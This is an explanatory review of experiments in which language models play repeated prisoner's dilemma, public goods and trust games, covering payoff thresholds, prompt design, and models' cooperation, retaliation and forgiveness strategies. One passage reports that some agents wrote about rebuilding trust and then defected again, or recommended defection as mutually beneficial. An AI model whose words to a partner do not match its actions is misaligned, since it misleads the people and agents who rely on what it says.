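# How language models reason about reputation, reciprocity and the last round in repeated games

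## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a language model is made to play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting (betraying the other), whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Researchers commonly use it as a simple model of cooperation between self-interested parties. The incentives change when the same two players play repeatedly, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Since at least 2023, researchers have had large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, play the repeated game to find out whether the models' choices follow this reasoning.

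According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the Rand Corporation and ran the first experiment in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story that gave the game its name, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess against each other. John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report, distinguished a game of fixed length from one with some chance of ending after every round, and most of the later experiments depend on this distinction.

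### A single game

Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, the temptation payoff. Two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran computer tournaments of the repeated game, set T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, and many studies with language models have used the same values.

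| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| Player defects | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the partner does. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who reason this way earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.

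Researchers usually also require that R exceed the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5. Without this condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

### Adding a next round

The game can be repeated by having the same two players continue after each round with probability d, the continuation probability, and stop with probability 1 − d. The game then lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average. Game theorists call the influence of expected later rounds on the current choice the shadow of the future. Roth and Murnighan first used this random stopping rule in the laboratory in 1978, according to *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of such experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016).

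Whether cooperation can now benefit a player depends on how the partner would respond to a defection. The harshest response is grim trigger, a strategy in which a player cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects in every later round. Dal Bó and Fréchette find the threshold for cooperation by comparing two plans for a player facing a grim-trigger partner.

If the player keeps cooperating, it earns R in every round played. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability d, the third with probability d², and so on, so its expected total is R/(1 − d).

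If the player defects in the first round, it earns T. The partner then defects in every later round, so the player does best to defect too and earn P in each round played. The total is T + dP/(1 − d).

Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying through by 1 − d gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player who defects gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Defection therefore breaks even when the expected number of later rounds is one, which is the case when each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another.

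Waiting does not help a player who wants to defect. In round five, the chance of a sixth round is the same as the chance of a second round was in round one, so comparing defection with cooperation gives the same result.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered models in tournaments with stopping probabilities that included 10%, 25% and 75%. Against a grim-trigger partner, the two plans have the following expected points.

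| Chance of stopping after each round | d | Average length | Keep cooperating | Defect at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 10 rounds | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 rounds | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.33 rounds | 4 | 5.33 |

A player who wants only points should therefore cooperate at 10% and 25%, and defect at 75%. Defecting loses 16 points in the longest game and gains only 1.33 in the shortest. Because 10% and 25% lie on the same side of the threshold, the grim-trigger calculation alone gives no reason to switch from cooperation to defection between them, though a player who does so may be responding sensibly to doubts about the partner.

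### What the threshold leaves open

Rational players can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is above 0.5, but they won't necessarily do so, because permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game is likely to last. Against a partner who will always defect, a player who cooperates earns 0 instead of 1 in that round and gains nothing later. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark of arrangements meant to get models to cooperate, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that repetition can support the cooperative outcome if the continuation probability is high enough, and they add that their theorem does not rule out everyone defecting throughout. Results known as folk theorems show more generally that if players are patient enough, almost any mixture of cooperation and defection can be an equilibrium.

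Steady mutual cooperation at d = 0.25 is therefore stronger evidence about how a model plays than constant defection at d = 0.9. A model that defects in every round at d = 0.9 may still have reasoned well, since it may expect its partner to do the same. But no equilibrium among players who care only about points can sustain cooperation at d = 0.25, so the cooperation must come from some other goal, a habit, or a failure to do the calculation.

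People do not reliably cooperate above the threshold either, though they cooperate more often than below it. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants, who each played several repeated games with different partners. In their seventh repeated game, people cooperated in the opening round 49% of the time when cooperation could be an equilibrium and 14% when it could not.

Part of the reason is that S does not appear in the formula. Dal Bó and Fréchette point to one experiment with a continuation probability of 0.75 in which people cooperated very little. Converted to the scale used here, its payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and −15. The threshold is still 0.5, but a player who is unsure of the partner has far more to lose if only they cooperate. Two other thresholds include S.

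### Five strategies

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing a move after any history of play. Five strategies come up often. The table shows how each one plays against a partner who defects in rounds one and two and cooperates in rounds three and four, whatever the player does (C stands for cooperate, D for defect).

| Strategy | Rule | Moves against D, D, C, C | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C, C, C, C | 6 |
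| Always defect | Defect in every round | D, D, D, D | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's previous move | C, D, D, C | 9 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for good | C, D, D, D | 11 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, switch if it earned 1 or 0 | C, D, C, C | 7 |

Win-stay lose-shift is the least intuitive of these. The player cooperates first and earns 0, so it switches to defection. Defection earns 1, which also counts as a loss, so the player switches back to cooperation just as the partner starts to cooperate, and then keeps cooperating.

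These scores don't give a general ranking of the strategies, because no strategy is best against every opponent. Always defect wins here only because the partner's moves are fixed in advance. Against a grim-trigger partner over four rounds, always defect earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, while tit-for-tat earns 12. Tit-for-tat is famous for winning both of Axelrod's tournaments, the second against a field of sixty-three entries, but in a close replication two decades later it finished fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

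### Which future matters

The future can matter in a repeated game because a particular partner may retaliate. Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you, as grim trigger and tit-for-tat do. It requires a partner who comes back and can see what the player did. Experimenters can remove the effect by changing the partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), one version of the prompt has the model play "the SAME other player" in each round. In the other version, the researchers told the model that its opponent would change and withheld the history with any particular opponent.

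Other players may also hear how a player has behaved. They may then defect against someone with a bad reputation even if that person never harmed them, and a good reputation can make it worthwhile to cooperate with someone unlikely to come back. This mechanism is called indirect reciprocity, and *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* contrasts it with direct reciprocity. It requires some way to pass on the information, which Tewolde and colleagues provide by giving each player a written record of the new partner's earlier games.

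Players in a repeated game may know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so players have the same reason to defect as in a single game, and reasoning backwards from there can undo cooperation in earlier rounds as well. When the ending is uncertain, players can't tell in advance which round will be the last. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compares the two kinds of game. Some of its games continued after each round with a stated probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and others ran for a stated 1, 2 or 4 rounds. The average lengths match, so any difference in play between the two kinds should come from knowing when the game ends, not from the number of rounds.

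Experimenters can misdescribe how a game ends without noticing. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described a game of random, hidden length with an upper limit that the players knew. But every game ran for fifteen rounds, and the prompt showed the current round number without mentioning when the game would end. Standard theory predicts defection throughout a fifteen-round game of known length, but sustained cooperation can be an equilibrium in the game the models actually faced. Whether cooperation looks like a mistake or a sensible choice therefore depends on how the game is described.

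### How a model takes its turn

A language model continues a text, called the prompt. To make the model a player, a researcher writes a program that turns the game into a prompt and the model's reply into a move. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, used a loop that later studies follow with small changes. In each round, they gave the model the payoffs as rules in ordinary English, the history of the game so far, and a question asking for a choice, which the model answered with a single letter. The program did the same for the other player, calculated the scores, and added both players' moves and scores to the history for the next round's prompt. Each game had ten rounds.

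Every prompt has to include the history of the game because the model keeps nothing between requests. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes its standard interface as "stateless", meaning that the caller must send the full conversation with every request. A beta feature can store a conversation on Anthropic's side, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. If a model retaliates in round three for a betrayal in round two, it can do so because the round-three prompt records the betrayal.

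The researcher decides how far back the model's memory goes. Tewolde and colleagues show the model only the last three rounds, so a partner's defection in round one is no longer in the prompt by round five. The model could still play grim trigger, because it would see its own run of defections since then, but it could not count a partner's defections over a long game.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) mostly did without a live opponent. They asked each model for an opening move, and then for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of an invented previous round, repeating each question fifty times. Each of the five strategies in the table above can be written as a set of answers to these questions, so the researchers could see which one a model came closest to. They could also calculate how a model would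 fare against opponents it had never met. The method misses any behaviour that depends on a longer history. Pal and colleagues also ran a version covering the previous two rounds, with 21 situations instead of five. Far less has been published about strategies with that longer memory, and they wanted to see whether models trained on the literature could still produce reasonable ones.

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Tewolde and colleagues set out the rules of the single game, then for the repeated version add a passage beginning "Here is the twist", in which they tell the model that it will meet the same partner again and that the partner will see its past moves. They also give an 80% chance of another round, which is well above the grim-trigger threshold, again 0.5 for their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They ask for percentages instead of a single move, such as 70 for one action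 and 30 for the other, and their program draws the move at random with those probabilities. They also ask most of their models to reason step by step before answering. Pal and colleagues ask for one character and "no explanation", so they get a clear choice but no stated reason for it.

None of these prompts contains the words "cooperate" or "defect". The choices are F and J, L and R, A0 and A1, or blue and yellow, because the researchers want to avoid loaded names. A model can still recognise the game. In a sample of reasoning that Tewolde and colleagues print, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only A0, A1 and four pairs of payoffs, writes "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". It then works through the dominance argument and assigns a probability of 100% to defection. A model that recognises the game may draw on what it has read about the game as well as on the payoffs, and researchers cannot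 separate the two by using neutral labels.

The statement of the goal may matter more than the labels. The derivations above assume a player who cares only about its own points, and Tewolde and colleagues write that objective into the prompt. The basic prompt of Pal and colleagues says only that the final reward is the total number of points. With that prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 opened with cooperation in all 50 trials. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", it cooperated in none of the 50, and it defected even after a round of mutual cooperation. OpenAI's GPT-5 opened with cooperation in all 50 trials under either wording. Cooperation rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when the payoffs and the number of rounds are the same.

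## What changes when a model is told that the game is repeated

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, tested whether a possible next round affects how models play. It gave six models the same payoffs in four games under two prompts, one for a single game and one for a repeated game. The models hardly cooperated in single games, but when the prompt announced repetition, they achieved more than half of the possible gain from cooperating.

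### The same games, once and repeatedly

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024), Qwen3-30B (a smaller model from Alibaba) and Gemini 3 Flash, both with and without reasoning before answering.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The others were:

- **Public goods game.** Three players each choose whether to put a point into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point from their own contribution.
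- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. If not, both earn the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.
- **Trust game.** The first player decides whether to invest more with the second. The second decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns.

Self-interested players who think a single round through will end up not cooperating in any of the four.

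Every combination of models played three times, including models paired with copies of themselves. The repeated games had a stated 80% chance of another round but actually ran for fifteen rounds. The researchers gave each round 80% of the weight of the one before, which approximates the average score in a game that stops at random.

The scores below put all four games on one scale, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

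| Game | Single | Repeated | Repeated, after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

These scores are payoffs, which don't always measure cooperation directly. They do in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2, so each cooperative move adds 1 point to the total. The average score therefore equals the share of cooperative moves, which rose from 10% to 77%. In the trust game, the two players together earn 20 points if the first player invests and 8 if not, whatever the second player does. The score of 0.89 thus measures how often first players invested, and only indirectly reflects whether second players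 shared.

Most of the little cooperation in single games came from GPT-4o. It cooperated about half the time in most games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game, while the other models nearly always defected. If one model in six cooperated half the time and the rest always defected, the score in the prisoner's dilemma would be 0.08, close to the 0.10 observed. Cooperating left GPT-4o with an average score of −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues saw cases where it identified the dominant action but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

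### Why some games improved more than others

The grim-trigger threshold does not explain the differences between games, since the traveller's dilemma had the lowest threshold but one of the lowest scores. The threshold is 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players who both name 5 earn 5 each, the best deviation earns 6, and mutual undercutting leads to 2, so the threshold is (6 − 5)/(6 − 2) = 0.25. For the second player in the trust game, it is (20 − 10)/(20 − 4) = 0.625. All four are below 0.8, so cooperation could be worthwhile in every game.

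Much of the shortfall began in the first round. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected at the start of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had given them a reason to retaliate, even when the prompt said the game was repeated. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do well in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or appears often in their training data. The trust game score is high because a first player whose partner shares has nothing to gain by refusing to invest.

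Scores varied less between models than between games. When games were repeated, the average scores were 0.50 for GPT-4o, 0.54 for Qwen3-30B, 0.59 for GPT-5.2, 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without for Gemini 3 Flash. A model can also raise its score by exploiting others, so these scores don't rank the models by cooperativeness.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The six models start with equal shares of the population, and at each of 1,000 steps a model's share grows or shrinks depending on how well it scores against the current mix. In single games this drove out GPT-4o and lowered the average score to 0.02, while in repeated games it raised the average to 0.99. The models don't learn during the simulation, so the improvement comes entirely from changes in who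 plays whom. The low score in the public goods game, for instance, seems to come largely from mixing the models, since some of them cooperate almost fully once the others have mostly gone.

### Does more reasoning lower cooperation?

Earlier experiments had suggested that reasoning makes models more selfish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a one-round, four-player public goods game in which a player who contributes 100 points gets 50 back. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first wrote out fifteen reasoning steps. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by about 58%.

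GPT-4o may have contributed less partly because it gave itself a selfish goal, which has little to do with reasoning as such. The prompt did not specify a goal, and the model wrote the list of steps itself. In the example that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

They also compared models from four companies with and without built-in reasoning. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 single games.

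| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The direction is the same everywhere, but the size of the effect is not. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning.

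Defection earns more in all of these games, so they can't show whether reasoning reduces cooperation when cooperation pays. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a fifteen-round game, which looks like a better test. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. They also chose between a group in which members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. Models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and never 5 or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and 69% of its contributions were 5 or fewer. Its groups earned about 40 tokens per player per round, roughly what they would earn if nobody contributed, compared with 48 for groups of GPT-4o.

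But these players could not easily practise direct reciprocity, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reshuffled their identities every round. Nobody could recognise a particular free-rider later and hold back contributions in response. Sanctions could still make contributing worthwhile, but o1-mini chose the group without them 72% of the time. Free-riding in that group earns more than contributing each round, and its main drawback is its effect on what the group as a whole does later.

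OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, giving 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run and also produced more free-riding than the other two, so this is weak evidence that contributions rise with more reasoning, but it does count against a steady decline.

These results are compatible with CoopEval's. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma games but only about half the time in CoopEval, even though Li and Shirado's payoffs were the same as CoopEval's multiplied by 100. The prompts may explain the difference, because CoopEval told the model to maximise its points and reason step by step, and Li and Shirado did neither. The two models that Tewolde and colleagues class as non-reasoning (Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning) also defected in CoopEval's single games. Tewolde and colleagues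 speculate that these models defect because developers now train all models on text from reasoning models.

In CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.77 points per round both with and without reasoning. This is probably the cleanest comparison available, because the underlying model is the same, though equal earnings need not mean identical moves. In a game where cooperation earns more whatever the other player does, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found that Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost uniformly, and more reliably than older models without reasoning. The newer models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

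Two results suggest that reasoning can reduce cooperation even when another round is likely enough to sustain it. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, OpenAI's o1 cooperated 4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 1% of the time when the chance of another round was 0.75, above the threshold of 0.54 for those payoffs. This was not necessarily a mistake, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used repeated games with a 99% chance of continuing, longer records of past moves often reduced cooperation, and removing the models' written reasoning often made the decline smaller.

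### Calculation or familiar advice

There are two possible explanations for why announcing repetition raises cooperation. A model may have worked out that defecting now would lose it more in later rounds than it gains now. Or the word "repeatedly" may call up standard advice from the training data, such as "cooperate in repeated games", which the model follows without checking whether it applies. Li and Shirado were concerned about the second possibility, so they didn't tell their models in advance that a ten-round version of their game would repeat.

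CoopEval's main comparison cannot separate calculation from following advice. The stated chance of another round was above the threshold for cooperation in every game, and it stayed above it in the prisoner's dilemma when the researchers tried 70% and 90%. A model would therefore have reason to cooperate whether it did the calculation or followed the advice. The prompt also states that the model's past moves "may influence" the other players' decisions, a hint the model could use without doing any arithmetic.

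The explanations make different predictions if the prompt changes in other ways.

| Change to the repeated game | If the model calculates | If the model follows familiar advice |
|---|---|---|
| Set the chance of another round to zero | It plays as in a single game | It cooperates more than in a single game |
| Keep the 80% chance but use payoffs of 3, 1.3, 1 and −1, which raise the threshold to 0.85 | It defects | It still cooperates |
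| State that the partner is a program that ignores past moves | It defects | It still cooperates |
| Describe the possible later rounds without words such as "repeated" | Little changes | Cooperation falls |

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* contains the first of these tests, because its games with a continuation probability of zero have the same incentives as its games of exactly one round. People cooperated at nearly the same rate in both, 9% and 10% of the time, but the models cooperated 33% of the time when the game was described as having a continuation probability of zero and 16% when it was described as lasting one round. Merely mentioning continuation seems to have roughly doubled the models' cooperation.

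Almost all of the average gap comes from two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time under the zero-probability description and 37.5% of the time in the one-round game. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 62.5% and 25%. GPT-4o showed a small difference in the same direction, DeepSeek-V3 showed a small one in the opposite direction, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly cooperated under either description. The percentages are based on only 32 decisions per model. The same session also included games with a positive chance of continuing, so some models may have carried over a way of playing from those games. Even so, it is hard to see how a calculation could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to cooperate every time when there was no next round.

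Other evidence suggests that telling models the game is repeated is not enough on its own to make them cooperate. Liu and colleagues told models that the game had a 99% chance of continuing with the same opponents. Without seeing any previous moves, the models cooperated close to zero in the public goods and trust games, but in most models cooperation rose sharply once they could see two past rounds. CoopEval's reputation prompt also contains the word "repeatedly", but the partner changes each round, and the average score reached only 0.32 at best.

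This still does not prove that the model is calculating. A model without any history cannot retaliate, which is a good reason to expect defection, but a model that ignored the announcement and only reacted to visible moves would behave the same way. The opening round of a repeated game avoids this problem because there are no earlier moves to react to. An experimenter could therefore compare opening moves under two prompts with the same payoffs and the same 80% chance of continuing. One prompt would say that the partner can respond to past moves, and the other would say that the partner is a program that ignores them. Defecting can reduce the model's later payoffs only under the first prompt.

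## How models answer a partner's cooperation or defection

A player who practises direct reciprocity is more likely to cooperate after the partner has cooperated than after the partner has defected. Researchers can measure this with four probabilities, p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), which give the player's chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The first letter is the player's previous move and the second is the partner's, so p(CD) applies when the player cooperated and the partner defected. These four probabilities and the chance of cooperating in the opening round make up a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the previous round.

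p(CD) measures how often a player cooperates right after its partner defected on it, so a low value indicates retaliation and a high value indicates forgiveness. p(DC) measures how often a player returns to cooperation after it defected and its partner cooperated. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both retaliate every time, so p(CD) is 0 for both, but p(DC) is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for grim trigger.

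### The strategies of five models

Pal and colleagues collected fifty answers for each situation, which give direct estimates of these probabilities. The table shows how many of the fifty were cooperative for each of five models, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Model | Opening round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
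| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B (from Meta) | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models kept up mutual cooperation. Four of them always retaliated against a defection, while Llama sometimes cooperated instead, as a generous tit-for-tat player does. The models differed mainly in what they did after retaliating. Claude's strategy is called Forgiver in the literature, which is a little misleading because it always retaliates for one round after a partner defects. It then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

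If a partner defects once and cooperates from then on, Claude's strategy would defect once in reply and then resume cooperation. GPT-5's would defect about twice on average. Gemini's would exploit the now cooperative partner for about fifty rounds, and GPT-4o's would do so forever.

The fifty identical answers are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' output nearly deterministic. The answers mostly confirm how a model responds to one particular prompt, not how it would respond to a slightly different one.

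Some responses became more discriminating when the prompt covered two previous rounds. GPT-5 never cooperated if the partner had defected after a round of mutual cooperation. But it cooperated in 46 of 50 trials if it had defected on the partner first and the partner had then defected on it. GPT-5 therefore treated retaliation differently from an unprovoked defection, which a memory-one strategy cannot do.

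Claude made a similar distinction about its own defections. In the later rounds of this version, it returned to cooperation in all 50 trials when its defection had responded to an earlier one by the partner, and in none when its defection had followed any other history. These answers suggest that Claude mostly resumes cooperation once it has retaliated, whereas the one-round version had made it look ready to make amends for any defection.

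Llama forgave an unprovoked defection in 38 of 50 trials, compared with 13 when it saw only one round. It never forgave two defections in a row. Liu and colleagues found a possible reason in the same model's reasoning traces, which often described cooperation as a signal that could preserve or repair trust after early defections.

Models that say they want to repair trust don't always go on to cooperate. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), where models could apologise and offer compensation after defecting, some agents wrote about rebuilding cooperation and then defected again. Some recommended the defecting option as mutually beneficial. The researchers could not tell whether these agents were trying to persuade their partners, had misread the payoffs, or had produced a message that didn't match their move.

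### Partners and rivals

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent earns more against it than a copy of it would. Pal and colleagues call a strategy a partner if it is a Nash equilibrium and cooperates fully with a copy of itself. They call a strategy a rival if it never earns less than its opponent. Always defect is a rival because an opponent can at best match its score.

In an endless game, where only the average score per round matters, all five models' strategies are partners. If the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only those of GPT-4o and Llama are still Nash equilibria. Claude's strategy fails because of how it treats an opponent who always defects:

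- In round one, Claude's strategy cooperates and the opponent earns 5.
- In round two, it retaliates and the opponent earns 1.
- Both have now defected, so in round three it cooperates again and the opponent earns another 5.

The opponent keeps alternating between 5 and 1, which averages 3 per round, exactly what it would earn by cooperating. In an endless game the opponent has nothing to gain by defecting. But if the game can stop, the order of the payoffs matters, because the 5 always comes before the 1 and the game may end in between. With a 99% chance of continuing, the constant defector expects

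(5 + 0.99 × 1)/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 301 points,

while a cooperator expects 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness, since it also retaliates once and then always cooperates after mutual defection.

Gemini's weakness is that it defects in the first round 18% of the time, so two copies of it sometimes start with a defection and earn 2.96 per round. Claude's strategy, which always opens with cooperation, earns 2.98 against Gemini.

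A constant defector earns 5 points once against GPT-4o's grim trigger and 1 point per round after that, or about 104 in total. Llama's strategy is more likely than Claude's to cooperate right after a partner defects, but it restarts cooperation after mutual defection only 56% of the time. It would cooperate with a constant defector in about 43% of rounds, and the defector would earn roughly 2.7 points per round, less than the 3 available from cooperation.

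A gain of 1 point in 300 is minor, and it arises because the usual payoffs put Forgiver right at the boundary where constant defection starts to beat cooperation (5 + 1 is exactly twice 3). In another experiment, Pal and colleagues tested payoffs past that boundary. They set R to 10, S to 0, T to 10 + x and P to x, so a higher x raises the payoffs for defecting. A constant defector facing Forgiver then averages 5 + x per round, which exceeds 10 once x is above 5. Claude still gave the same answers for every x from 0 to 9. At x = 9, 89% of a million randomly generated memory-one opponents would have scored more against its strategy than a copy of it would. GPT-5 adapted better, cooperating after mutual defection 49 times in 50 at x = 1 but only 24 times in 50 at x = 9.

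Pal and colleagues ran a simulated tournament among the five models' strategies for each of fifteen experiments, and Claude's strategy still won twelve. But the margins could be tiny. In the first tournament, GPT-5's strategy beat Claude's by about 0.0001 points in total payoff across all five pairings. The opponents were also mostly cooperative. Against a constant defector, Forgiver alternates between payoffs of 0 and 1 and averages only 0.5 per round, so its success depends on meeting few such opponents.

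### One added sentence

The models' strategies changed a great deal when Pal and colleagues added a single sentence to the prompt. They tried nine different sentences, and the table shows the closest matching strategy for some of them. Many of the matches are approximate.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
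| "Think about winning" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

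Adding "Think about winning" to the prompt made Claude and GPT-4o always defect and Gemini almost always defect. Constant defection scored poorly in a simulated tournament among the resulting strategies. Llama's grim trigger came first with an average of 1.82 points per round and GPT-5's strategy came second with 1.64, while Claude and GPT-4o averaged 1.26 each. All five models had averaged at least 2.9 in the tournament without the added sentence.

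When told to "Play like a pro", Claude returned to cooperation after defecting on a cooperative partner in 5 of 50 trials, compared with all 50 without that sentence. Llama's figure fell from 49 to 0. If a model changes strategy when an instruction sets a new goal, that doesn't necessarily mean it had no strategy of its own, because models are supposed to follow instructions. People would probably also play differently if an experimenter told them to think about winning. But "Play like a pro" doesn't clearly set a new goal.

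Retaliation was much more stable. Across the original prompt, the four competitive sentences and "Play like a pro", only Llama cooperated right after a partner's defection, in 13 trials under the original prompt. Llama retaliated in all 50 trials even when told to be a saint. These models generally seem to retaliate unless the prompt asks for kindness. Labels such as "Forgiver" are less reliable because they depend on how a model behaves after retaliating, which a few words in the prompt can change.

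Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the payoffs by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the incentives. They ran 10,000 ten-round games in five languages, with each of five commercial models playing copies of itself. Cooperation still changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models.

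The prompts also told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. When no displayed payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger payoff scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when told they were cooperative. It is hard to describe any of these models as cooperative or selfish without specifying the units of the payoffs.

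A researcher would need to find a strategy under many equivalent prompts before attributing it to a model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes such a test, which keeps the payoffs and the ten rounds fixed while varying the wording of the game, the persona and the format of the history.

### From GPT-4 to later models

In the first well-known study of forgiveness, Akata and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every remaining round.

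Researchers tested whether the prompt caused GPT-4's unforgiving play by changing the order and names of the options, replacing points with dollars or coins, adding cover stories and lengthening the game. GPT-4 remained mostly unforgiving. It also defected throughout when they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, so failing to notice the pattern doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

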